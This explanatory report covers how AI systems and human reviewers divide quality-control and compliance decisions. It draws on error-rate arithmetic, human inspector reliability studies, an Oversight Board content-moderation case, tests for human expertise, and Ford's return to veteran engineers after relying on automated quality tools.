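# Human review of AI decisions in quality control and compliance work

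## What does it mean for an AI to make a quality decision?

An AI makes a quality decision when its output determines what happens next to an item, such as whether a unit ships or is scrapped, or whether a post stays online or comes down. Quality control means checking products, records or content against a standard and deciding whether each one passes. People did most of it by eye through the twentieth century, with the help of gauges and checklists. Machines that follow fixed rules took over part of the work, though they often needed someone to interpret the results. Machine learning models, which pick up patterns from example data, now handle checks that once seemed to need an expert.

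Under full automation, the AI's decision takes effect without a person looking at the individual case. A hybrid arrangement is any division of decision-making between an AI system and people. A common claim is that people and AI together outperform full automation. Testing this claim requires a way to count mistakes and a realistic estimate of how well people inspect on their own, because a reviewer who misses a fifth of all defects is an unreliable safeguard.

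### From an image to a verdict

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, makes ceramic components that must be free of hairline cracks, chips and voids. Inspectors there used to train for one to two years, then spend up to an hour examining each part under a microscope. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) describes the AI system that replaced this process. Following one part through the system shows most of what goes into an automated quality decision.

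A technician first scans the part with an optical camera, which records the surface to a depth of a few microns, and with acoustic imaging, which reaches through the whole thickness to find flaws a camera cannot detect. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* explains that staff scan the ceramic billets, the starter pieces, before anyone spends money machining them. Software then cuts each image into small patches, compares them with patterns learned from earlier images, and produces an anomaly score, which rises as a patch looks less like those patterns. One image takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. A web application lists the highest scores first, and an operator looks at the raw image beside a marked-up copy and confirms or overrides the finding. If neither the software nor the operator can classify an anomaly, the part leaves the line for manual examination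 or engineering review. Sandia aims to catch more than 99% of defects, but this is not yet a measured result.

Without an operator, the score alone does not determine what happens to the part, so somebody has to choose a threshold. The system then scores the image and fails the part if the score is above the threshold or passes it if the score is below. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) describes the general process, based on work with automotive, aerospace and coatings firms. The system takes a sample at a fixed interval or production stage. A model assigns the sample a label, which may be a number, a yes or no, or a category, and a database stores the label with a timestamp and ideally a measure of the model's confidence.

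*Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) lists three ways to arrive at the score. A classifier sorts the image directly into good or bad. Another method reconstructs the normal background, subtracts it from the image and looks for defects in what remains. Template methods compare the image with a reference image of a good item.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that any test result is the end of a chain of operations, and that changing any condition along the chain may change the result. He applied this to inspection by eye, by instrument and by automatic recorder. A new lamp or a new supplier of raw material can therefore change the scores, even if the parts are no worse than last week's.

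### Records, figures and posts

Compliance checks have the same form. A drug maker keeps a batch record, a log of every step and measurement in making one lot of medicine. The item under inspection is the record, the input is its text or scanned pages, and the model's score expresses how likely it is that an entry is missing or out of range. The lot is held if the score is above the threshold, and the record moves on towards release if it is below. When software extracts a figure from an invoice or a financial report, a second check can score the chance that the figure differs from the source. An online platform scores a user's post for the chance that it breaks a rule. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* treats all auditing as inspection applied to systems, and on that view compliance work is also a form of inspection.

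Some document defects are much harder to catch than others. *VADE* (2026) tested a simple inspector on 133 flawed analyses, 56 in finance and 77 in law, whose defects had come to light when an independent attempt to reproduce the analysis gave a different answer. The inspector read each analysis with the underlying evidence and looked for problems, and a further pass followed that could see the first report. This process found 57% of the defects, missed 32% entirely, and found the rest in part. It caught most numeric errors and missing evidence, but missed 7 of the 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Of the 42 defects it missed entirely, 29 were serious enough that the repair changed the core conclusion. Reproduction had already caught all 133 defects, so these figures don't give the inspector's detection rate on defects in general.

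### Counting the mistakes

A pass-or-fail check can make two kinds of error. An escape is a defective item that the check wrongly passed, and a false reject is a good item that it wrongly failed. Many papers use "false negative" and "false positive" instead, but the meanings of these terms vary. Usually a "positive" is a detected defect, so an escape is a false negative. However, *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, which covers the inspection of vials of injectable medicine, counts a defective vial rated good as a false positive in its formulas.

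The detection rate is the share of defective items that the check catches. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of good items that the check passes. Estimating either one requires items whose true condition is already known, and these can be hard to find for rare defects. Sandia's engineers see some kinds of flaw once in a thousand parts or less, so they make their own examples by marking parts or hitting them with a hammer.

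Suppose a factory makes 10,000 units, of which 100 (1%) are defective. The AI catches 95% of defective units and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. It therefore catches 95 defective units and misses 5, but it also rejects 495 of the 9,900 good units. Of the 590 units it rejects, about 84% are good.

Nothing is broken in this system. The low figure comes from the base rate, the share of defective items among everything that arrives. If p is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the share of good units failed, the share of rejects that are truly defective is

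pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

With the same D and F and a base rate of 10%, the share is 68%. At one defect in a thousand, it drops to about 2%. Most factories have low defect rates. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* notes that manufacturers mostly stay in business by running processes with high yields. See and colleagues write that at one defect in a million, human detection of defects becomes ineffective, and engineers instead watch for drift in the process that would produce them.

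Lowering the threshold fails more defective units and more good ones, so escapes fall and false rejects rise. Raising it has the opposite effect. The table uses the same 10,000 units. Its middle row is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for a stricter and a more lenient setting of the same model.

| Setting | Defects caught | Escapes | False rejects | Rejects truly defective | Balanced accuracy |
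|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, fails 15% of good units | 99 | 1 | 1,485 | 6% | 92% |
| Middle: catches 95%, fails 5% of good units | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 95% |
| Lenient: catches 80%, fails 1% of good units | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% | 89.5% |

The middle row has the best balanced accuracy but isn't necessarily the right setting, because balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally and they rarely contribute equally to a factory's costs. Suppose an escape costs E, a false reject costs R, and the model's scores are calibrated, so that about 10% of items scored 10% likely to be defective are defective. If an item has probability q of being defective, passing it costs qE on average and failing it costs (1 − q)R. Failing it is cheaper when q is above R / (R + E). If an escape costs 99 times as much as a false reject, the system should fail any item with more than a 1% chance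 of a defect. The model estimates q, but people have to set E and R, so they make part of every decision in advance even under full automation.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is badly misleading when defects are rare. A system that passed every unit in the example would be 99% accurate and would catch no defects. (Its balanced accuracy would be 50%.) This matters when a vendor or a paper compares an AI with a human inspector. *DualFusionNet*, a 2026 paper on fabric inspection, reports 99.74% accuracy for its model and compares this with earlier reports that manual inspection misses 25% to 40% of defects. Accuracy and the share of defects missed are different measures. In a batch of 10,000 with 100 defects, 99.74% accuracy means 26 wrong verdicts, and all 26 could be missed defects. A model with that accuracy might miss 26% of the defects, about as many as the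 better human inspectors, or it might miss none.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the AI decides alone. The threshold turns its score into a verdict, and nobody looks at the individual item. Sandia's ceramics team does not yet work this way, but Jesse Adamczyk, the process engineer who leads the project, told Buntz he expects it to after some years if results stay consistent and defects do not get through.

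At Sandia, the AI currently advises, and the operator has the final say on whether a part passes. The web application lists the most likely defects first, so that an operator can reject a bad part on the first finding instead of scanning surfaces for 45 minutes. But an operator who trusts the ranking and stops partway down the list has in effect let the AI decide about the remaining images.

The AI can also decide while a person checks some cases, as in Oppermann and colleagues' model of factory inspection. Monitoring is mostly automatic. People step in when the system raises an alert, or when they choose to pull up results for a spot check or because a regulation requires it, and they can then override the label. How well this works depends on which cases reach the person and on whether someone who mostly watches a machine can stay alert, which See and colleagues expect automation to make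 harder.

Finally, the human and the machine can do different parts of the task. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing* sets out a standard breakdown of visual inspection into four steps: present the item, search it for possible flaws, decide whether a flaw puts it outside the specification, and accept or reject it. According to See and colleagues, people do worst at search, so the natural split is for the machine to search and the person to decide. They cite airport baggage screening, where automation may help to find suspicious shapes and a human officer judges whether the bag meets the criteria for rejection. However, this split makes any weakness in human judgement matter more.

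### How reliable are inspectors without AI?

Every hybrid arrangement relies on a person at some point, so it matters how well inspectors perform unaided. Judi See measured this at the US nuclear weapons sites in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), in which 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect.

*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides presented while the work was under way, describes the study's design. The parts were small foil tabs from components critical to both detonation and safety, and the defects included creases, tears, fingerprints and misplaced foil. Participants had routinely inspected parts on the job for at least a year, and they trained on the tabs until they reached 90% accuracy. Each then spent about a minute on each of 100 tabs, judging whether it was defective, rating their confidence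 in that judgment, naming any defects and thinking aloud. Afterwards they inspected 40 more tabs that a previous inspector had judged with low or medium confidence.

The weapons inspectors correctly rejected 85% of the defective items but also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. In the batch of 10,000, this would mean 15 escapes and 3,465 false rejects, and about one in 40 rejected units would be defective. The industry average for detection is 80%, according to See, so these inspectors were only slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting defects, and their scrap rate was unusually high.

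The batch figures don't predict how people will perform, because people's error rates change from one job to the next. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* cites many studies in which both kinds of inspector error change systematically with the quality and complexity of incoming items, contrary to the usual assumption in sampling plans. People also adjust their threshold for calling something a defect. Inspectors of nuclear components, for example, have good reason to reject when in doubt. In the experiment behind *Limits to Human Optimization in Inspection Performance*, ten subjects adjusted their thresholds according to how common defects were and the consequences of each kind of error, although they often fell back on simpler rules when the task grew complicated.

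See used the 40 extra tabs to test whether inspectors' confidence ratings could guide repeat inspection. A factory would send only the doubtful items to a second person and save the cost of inspecting everything twice. Early in the study See thought this might improve accuracy, but the full results showed that it was neither an effective nor an efficient way to do so. A likely reason, though See's summary does not offer one, is that an inspector who never notices a crack has no cause for doubt, so they pass the item with high confidence and it never reaches the second inspector.

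See's 85% is close to the most commonly quoted figure for human inspection, that inspectors miss 20% to 30% of defects. See and colleagues trace this range to *Human Reliability in Quality Control*, a 1975 volume by Colin Drury and J. G. Fox, and give it as the typical error rate for complex inspection tasks. For very simple accept-or-reject checks, they cite a minimum error rate of about 1 in 1,000. The original range covers both missed defects and false alarms, so quoting it as a miss rate narrows its meaning. This is often harmless because misses usually outnumber false alarms, but in See's experiment false alarms were more frequent.

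Other figures vary widely around that range. The work on defect classification quoted above on yields reports that people detect 50% to 80% of defects in machined products, and that reaching the upper end takes considerable training. See and colleagues mention detection rates of around 50% in recent studies of liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to reveal surface cracks. Even among the foil tabs, accuracy in the preliminary results ranged from about 10% for some defect types to about 90% for others.

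Individual inspectors also differ. For the Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days doing ten inspection tasks on a Boeing 737 and prepared test pieces. One task was to find cracks growing from under rivet heads, and the researchers calculated how long a crack had to be for each inspector to find it 90% of the time. That length was between 0.16 and 0.36 inch for eleven of the inspectors and 0.91 inch for the twelfth. Doing well on one task did not predict doing well on another, so a manager could not simply have picked out the good inspectors. For most of the twelve, failures of search affected performance more than failures of judgement.

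People checking records do no better. In the human part of *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), unaided reviewers found 54 (56%) of the 97 errors that other people had made naturally in spreadsheets. They caught 69% of execution slips but only 48% of planning errors, where the spreadsheet's creator had set up the wrong calculation. The rule-based checking software of the time caught almost none of the errors.

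## What contextual judgement do automated systems miss?

Contextual judgement is the use of relevant facts about a case that are absent from the AI's input, its training data or the written standard. A good reason to add a human inspector to an AI system is that the inspector may know such facts. Better detection is rarely the reason, because unaided inspectors commonly miss a fifth of defects.

People often use the phrase more loosely, for anything an expert notices and a machine misses. One way to separate the two meanings is to ask whether an ideal inspector, with unlimited time and no mistakes, would get the case right from exactly the same input as the system. If not, the gap is one of information, and closing it takes a new fact rather than a stronger model. If the inspector would get it right, the input was sufficient and the gap is one of reasoning (taken broadly, to include seeing),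 which a better model may close.

### Facts that never reach the system

Suppose a company that makes steel brackets changes supplier. The new steel is more brittle, so a hairline mark that used to be cosmetic now tends to grow into a crack. The mark looks the same on camera, so the model gives it the same score and the bracket ships. The purchasing manager, who knew about the new steel, could have stopped the shipment.

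Suppose a company sells the same bracket to two customers, one who hangs garden gates and one who fastens aircraft seats. The chance of a defect is the same for both, but a missed defect would do far more harm in the aircraft, so the threshold for rejecting a bracket should be much lower there. A system that inspects only a picture of the bracket can't make this adjustment, because the picture doesn't show who ordered it.

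*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from emergency medicine. Doctors judge how dangerous a case of bleeding in the gut is with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts about the patient, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Blood-thinning drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score leaves them out. The patient's electronic record may not mention them either, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

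Other facts do not exist yet when the AI decides. Oppermann and colleagues point out that quality problems often emerge later in production or after it, so whether a part should pass may depend on complaints that arrive weeks after it is inspected. An inspector on the line lacks that information too, and a data feed could get it to the AI as quickly as a phone call could get it to the inspector.

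Adding an input closes this kind of gap if somebody knows in advance which fact to record. Supplier codes and customer names are easy to plan for, but a fact that matters once, such as a forklift hitting a machine during the night shift, is much harder because nobody creates a database field for it.

### The same mark on different products

Asphalt shingles are uneven by design. Klein (2026), in *Automated Visual Inspection*, explains that an irregular patch may be acceptable texture, while a similar-looking patch caused by lost granules or a blister is a defect. Similarly, a small flaw in solder may be harmless in one place and critical in another. Klein works for Zetamotion, an inspection vendor, and argues for the kind of human-reviewed system such vendors sell, but the examples are plausible.

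Missed context covers two different problems. If the verdict depends on the product variant and the image does not show the variant, the system lacks information that a variant label would supply. If the verdict depends on the surrounding texture, the image already contains everything needed.

*Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures and text, can make better use of an image. In one example, the model flagged a piece of fruit as abnormal, but comparing the suspicious region with the same region of a good item suggested that it was normal variation. In another, the model passed a screw until a close-up of the shank revealed a defect.

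Systems also seem able to learn many variant-dependent verdicts from corrections. Klein describes an installation at Aviation Glass, which makes glass for aircraft interiors, with 46 product variants and 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Staff clarified a lot at first and less as the system learned from their corrections. Klein also reports 99.99% detection accuracy there but gives no count of escapes, and when defects are rare, a system can miss most of them and still have high accuracy.

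### Defects that nobody has shown the system

A classifier trained on scratches and dents can label a part only as scratched, dented or good. It will assign a new kind of contamination to whichever category it most resembles, which may be "good". Factories that produce few defects have few examples for training, so some generate artificial images of defects. Klein warns that an artificial scratch can look convincing even if the manufacturing process could not physically produce it, and that a model may learn to recognise quirks of the image generator instead of the defect.

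Anomaly detection learns only from good items, so it doesn't need examples of defects. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type. Like Sandia's software, it compares small patches of a new image with earlier ones. It stores only patches from good images, and it marks a new patch as anomalous if it differs too much from the most similar stored patch.

The system often missed broken pieces of wall plugs, an empty vial, thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly, although in principle it should detect any new defect, even one that no engineer has imagined. It did find very small flaws in rice and walnuts. It probably missed the absent parts because a patch of bare background looks normal by itself, and only a view of the whole item shows that something should be there. Anyone can see that a vial is empty, so the failure to flag it is a gap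 in reasoning. By contrast, some defects in the cans were barely visible to the human eye, and a reviewer looking at the same pictures would have struggled too.

Results depend heavily on the benchmark. The best methods already get nearly perfect scores on the best-known one, MVTec AD, which has images of 15 types of product and surface. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. The method in *NFAD* (2026) reached a perfect AUROC on eight of the 15 types, but averaged 91.5% on Real-IAD, a harder collection that shows items from several angles.

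MVTec AD 2 is harder still, with eight products that include transparent vials, reflective cans and loose piles of rice. Entrants to a 2026 competition had to outline the defects, and the organisers ranked them by F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that are marked. Roming and colleagues scored 57.4%, against 53.8% for the previous year's best system and 3.7% for PatchCore, an older method. They scored 88.5% on fabric and 11.6% on cans. These figures are not detection rates, because a system that outlines only half of a scratch has still found it.

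### Changed conditions

A model learns how good items look with a particular camera, lamp and background. As Deming's argument about inspection conditions implies, dust on the lens or an ageing lamp can therefore change every score at once, making real defects harder to distinguish from other changes.

Changes in image conditions can greatly lower a detector's score. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) tests CFLOW-AD, an existing detector, on MVTec AD images altered in four ways, including changes to brightness, contrast and focus. Its score fell from 91.6% on clean images to an average of 57.1% on the altered ones, where guessing would give about 50%. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), changing only the background lowered popular detectors' scores by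 1.7 to 16 percentage points and sometimes changed which detector performed best.

Engineers have made more progress on changes in lighting than on missing parts. MVTec AD 2 includes the same scenes under familiar lighting and under a mixture of familiar and new lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) cites a detector whose score for locating defects dropped by 51.1% under the mixture. The score of the 2026 system by Roming and colleagues fell only from 57.4% to 54.4%. They randomly brightened or darkened the images of good items by up to 20%, so that the stored patches covered a range of lighting, and used a newer vision model.

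Smaller tests of lighting are noisy. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), one lighting change lowered AUROC by 5.1 points for one version of a model and 1.7 points for another, but each comparison had only 4 to 12 normal images per product. Engineers can prepare a model only for changes they expect. An inspector who notices a smear on the lens knows that the parts have not changed, and can clean the lens.

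### Standards that nobody wrote down

Written specifications leave out much of what inspectors know. Klein says experienced staff know why the same mark leads to different decisions depending on the zone of the product, the stage of production or the customer. Oppermann and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and note that people find it hard to put into words. Companies can also lose it when experienced staff leave, as Ford did.

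An AI can learn from experts' verdicts without the experts having to put their reasoning into words, but experts disagree. According to Klein, one supplier may pass what another fails, and inspectors outlining the same bubble can draw it in several defensible ways. A model trained on one shift's verdicts therefore copies that shift's habits along with its knowledge. Klein recommends that inspectors first compare their decisions and agree on rules for severity and borderline cases. Until they do, the model has no single standard to learn, and a human reviewer adds another personal one.

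### The breast cancer post

Compliance rules add a further difficulty because their exceptions often depend on why someone did something. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted an image with a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer. The image was pink, matching the international awareness campaign "Pink October". It contained eight captioned photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier detected the post, and Facebook's automated system removed it.

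Facebook (now Meta), the owner of Instagram, banned uncovered female nipples but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. The classifier correctly detected nipples in the image, but the automated systems did not recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top left, and so missed the exception. A careful person could have made the right decision from the image alone.

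The user appealed to Facebook, which had said publicly that the pandemic had reduced its review capacity and that not every appeal would reach a person. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, whose decisions on whether the company must restore content are binding. According to Meta, the Board selected the case on 1 December 2020. Facebook restored the post early that month, too late for the October campaign. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the full decision of 28 January 2021 (case 2020-004-IG-UA), records that Facebook learned of the mistake only through the Board's process.

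Facebook argued that the Board should drop the case because the post was back online, and that it should judge the outcome regardless of whether a machine or a person had produced it. The Board rejected the first argument and overturned the removal. It accepted that platforms need automation to detect content, but held that enforcement by automation alone, with little ability to understand context, removes too much legitimate speech.

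The written rules were part of the problem. Instagram's short guidelines simply banned nudity, so under them the removal was correct. Facebook's longer standard gave the purposes of the ban, which were to protect people sensitive to such images and to keep out images of minors or people who had not consented. A moderator who had read only the short version would have needed to understand those purposes, or know of the exception, to leave the post up.

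The Board asked Facebook to clarify the guidelines and made six recommendations about automation:

- improve the detection of text inside images
- tell users which specific rule it has applied to their content
- tell them when automation took the action
- let them appeal automated nudity decisions to a person
- continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, and reverse the mistakes
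- publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers reverse

The audit would be most useful for finding errors, because an appeal corrects a mistake only if the user complains, and an error rate can't be calculated from a single case. Meta assessed whether it was feasible to offer appeals to a person, which some laws now require, and declined the recommendation. The Oversight Board noted Meta's refusal in a later decision that overturned another removal under the same nudity standard.

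### Broken legs

The post was a real exception, but people also see exceptions where there are none. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example of a real one. A formula based on a professor's habits predicts with 90% confidence that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because the injury is easy to verify and almost settles the outcome by itself. It is also too rare for a formula built on ordinary evenings to have included it.

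Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that experts who can override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Decades of comparisons have found that statistical prediction is, on average, modestly more accurate than expert judgement.

Suppose an AI inspects 1,000 items and gets 950 right. Twenty of its 50 errors come from a change of steel supplier, and a reviewer who knows about the change corrects all 20. The same reviewer also overrides 60 other verdicts because the parts look odd, 50 of which were right. The reviewer has fixed 30 errors and created 50, so the number of correct verdicts falls to 930, even though knowing about the supplier change was useful.

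In a pass-or-fail decision, every override either fixes an error or creates one. If wrongly passing an item is as harmful as wrongly failing one, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. Otherwise, the share that must be right depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as does the AI's threshold for passing an item.

### A test for human information

A human reviewer can be less accurate than an AI model and still notice relevant facts that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy can therefore mislead a factory that wants to know whether its reviewers notice such facts. *Auditing for Human Expertise* proposes a better test, which is to check whether human judgements still predict the outcome among cases that the model cannot distinguish.

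In a hypothetical example, a model cannot distinguish between 200 castings and gives each a 10% chance of being defective. The score is calibrated, so 20 of them are defective. Two inspectors, Ana and Ben, each examine all 200 without seeing the other's verdicts.

| Inspector | Verdict | Castings | Truly defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reject | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Ana | Accept | 160 | 8 | 5% |
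| Ben | Reject | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Ben | Accept | 160 | 16 | 10% |

The castings Ana rejects are six times as likely to be defective as the ones she accepts, so her verdicts add information to the model's score. Ben's verdicts add none, since the castings he rejects are defective as often as the ones he accepts. Yet Ana makes 36 errors (28 false rejects and 8 escapes), while a system that accepted every casting would make 20, so a decision based on accuracy alone would have removed her from the review.

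Whether the factory can use Ana's knowledge depends on the relative costs of escapes and false rejects. If an escape costs five times as much as a false reject, rejecting a casting is worthwhile when its chance of being defective is above one in six. The factory should then reject the 40 castings that Ana rejected, which lowers the total cost of errors from 100 to 68, measured in units of one false reject. If the two errors cost the same, rejecting a casting is worthwhile only when that chance is above one in two, and Ana's opinion doesn't change any decisions.

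A pattern like Ana's could also arise by luck. Alur and colleagues estimate how easily, using these steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs to the model are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and on heads swap the two human verdicts while leaving the inputs and outcomes in place.
3. Count the human errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this many times and find the share of shuffled data sets in which the humans do at least as well as they really did.

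If people add no information beyond the inputs, swapping their verdicts within a pair should make no difference on average. The hypothesis being tested is that, once the inputs X are known, the human prediction Ŷ is independent of the outcome Y (Y ⊥ Ŷ | X). A very small share in the last step is evidence against this hypothesis.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. They treated each doctor's decision to admit or discharge a patient as a prediction of whether the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or come back after being sent home. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients and would have caught 98% of those who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

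The doctors still knew something the score did not capture. In 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine inputs, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. Fewer than one in a thousand data sets with shuffled decisions matched the doctors' real performance. No algorithm using only those inputs could have captured everything behind their decisions.

The result shows that the information exists, but not what it is or how useful it is. Patients' use of blood thinners is a plausible candidate, and if a hospital added it to the score, the doctors' advantage might shrink. The other 956 pairs gave no evidence either way because both patients in each pair had the same decision or the same outcome. The test also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is not quite true here because admission makes urgent treatment easier to give. However,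 a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment, and the researchers counted readmissions among patients sent home.

Pairing works poorly for images, because no two photographs are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases within which no model from a chosen set has much predictive power, meaning that the covariance between any model's prediction and the outcome is no larger than a small number α. If human predictions have a covariance C with the outcome inside such a group, a simple regression on those predictions has a squared error at least 4C² − 2α lower than that of any model in the set. When C is zero, the regression gives the human predictions no weight.

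One study compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 patients (29.6% of the sample), so they could not distinguish those in the group who had the condition from those who did not. Within that group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without the condition and recognised 84.0% of those with it. That radiologist's balanced accuracy was about 63%, and the other two reached 60% and 56%, compared with 50% for the algorithms.

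The radiologists and the algorithms saw only the X-rays, so the radiologists' advantage was in reasoning. A better-trained algorithm might remove that advantage. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the apparent advantage may be a habit of interpretation that radiologists share.

A factory can run the same kind of check on its own records if it learns the true condition of both accepted and rejected items. It can then add a fact it suspects the inspectors are using, such as the supplier code, to the model's inputs and repeat the check. If the inspectors' verdicts no longer help predict defects, that fact explained their advantage over the model, and the factory can automate that part of their judgement.

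### What data, inputs and newer models can close

The remedies differ from gap to gap.

| Gap | Type | What can close it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, customer or use | Information | A data field for the fact | Facts nobody thought to record |
| Same mark, different verdict | Information if the image hides the variant, otherwise reasoning | A variant label, a reference image | Borderline marks |
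| Unfamiliar defect | Reasoning, if the defect is visible | Anomaly detection, better vision models | Missing parts, very faint flaws |
| Changed conditions | Reasoning, unless the change hides the defect | More varied training images | Changes nobody expected |
| Unwritten standard | Information | Verdicts on which experts agree | Cases on which they disagree |
| Purpose of a rule | Both | A model that reads the content and the full rule together | Intentions that the content does not reveal |

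Vision-language models, the newest of these remedies, can take a written exception along with an image, which a nudity classifier alone cannot do. For factory work, the main benchmark comparing them with people is MMAD, which has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 product images. Chen and colleagues gave each model one reference image of a good item and compared the results with human scores from the original benchmark.

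| | Is it defective? | Where is the defect? | What is the object? | Average of all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2% | 92.3% | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| Other people | 86.9% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 67.2% | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 95.2% | 75.8% |

Both models were better than the experts at naming the object but clearly worse at finding what was wrong with it. Neither is its maker's newest model, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

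Part of the shortfall comes from how the models process images. Chen and colleagues had a small open model examine close-ups of suspicious regions before confirming or changing its answer. Its accuracy at spotting defective items rose from 73.1% to 78.9% without any retraining. On the MVTec AD images, the second look corrected 55 wrong answers and made 14 right ones wrong, well above the one-in-two success rate that Meehl's warning requires. However, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on one of the four image collections. On another, which includes errors in how parts are arranged, it still reached only 69.5%.

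Training on suitable data also helps. In *AD-Copilot*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute the models' weakness to training data that comes mostly from the web and looks little like factory images. They built a large set of inspection images with descriptions and questions, and the model they trained on it scored 82.3% on MMAD, beating human experts on several tasks.

*RobustMAD* (2026) criticises MMAD for using multiple-choice questions, because inspectors ask open-ended ones. MMAD also supplies only images and questions, with nothing about suppliers, customers or past complaints, so even a system with a perfect score would still lack that information.

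## What did Ford learn from relying on automated quality systems?

In June 2026, executives at the US carmaker Ford said they had learned that automated quality tools work poorly if experienced engineers leave before passing on what they know. Ford soon became the standard example of a company that trusted AI with quality and had to bring people back. The popular version of the story contains several errors, though, and Ford changed so much else in the same years that nobody can tell how much the veteran engineers achieved.

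### The executives' account

Ford briefed reporters on 24 June 2026, the day before the market research firm JD Power ranked it first among mainstream brands for new-car quality. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* carries Bloomberg's report of the call. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected a high-quality product from introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had". (The Verge heard "adjusting" instead of "ingesting", so it isn't certain what Ford did with the requirements.)

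Drawing on The Verge's report, Jacobs writes in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers* that experienced engineers left the company and much of what they knew, often never written down, did not reach the data that trained the AI. Stan (2026) adds in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that the tools amplified weak inputs when they should have caught design flaws. In these reports, Ford's executives do not name the tools that fell short or say how many defects those tools missed.

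### How a company loses what its engineers know

When staff leave, a company can lose the unwritten standards described in the previous section. Ford's account is about this loss, and an invented example shows why it is easy to overlook.

Suppose the written requirement for a wiring connector is that it must survive 120°C. One engineer remembers an old model in which road salt got into the connector because it faced forwards. Since then, she has turned the connector round whenever a draft showed it facing forwards. The fault has not come back, so there are no recent warranty claims about it, and nobody has added a rule. An AI tool that learns from the requirements and recent claims would not flag a forward-facing connector. While she works there, her corrections hide this gap. After she retires, the tool passes the next forward-facing draft, and customers start returning corroded connectors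 a few years later.

A fault that someone reliably prevents rarely appears in the data, so the best engineers' knowledge may be the most poorly recorded. A company can lose a lot of that knowledge before any measure of quality gets worse, and by then it may have no one left who can recognise the tool's mistakes or correct them. It can rehire these engineers if they are available, as Ford did, but asking them what they know before they leave would be cheaper.

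### Who the veterans are and what they do

In its press release on the ranking, Ford (2026) said it had hired roughly 300 veteran engineers. On the call, executives said 350 over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. Ford later told the car website Motor1 that it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", as Rosenholtz reports in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. The 350 therefore includes people who had never left, and headlines about 350 "rehired" engineers overstate how many came back. Ford has not explained why the two totals differ. The release gives its figure in a passage on vehicle engineering, so the larger number may include other departments.

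The quality inspectors in Bloomberg's headline do much of their work before there is anything to inspect. Ford describes them as internal auditors, free from daily production schedules, who run mandatory weekly design reviews. They look for ways a part could fail and try to fix those problems before the drawings reach the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Jacobs reports that they help decide how Ford collects and interprets the data for its models.

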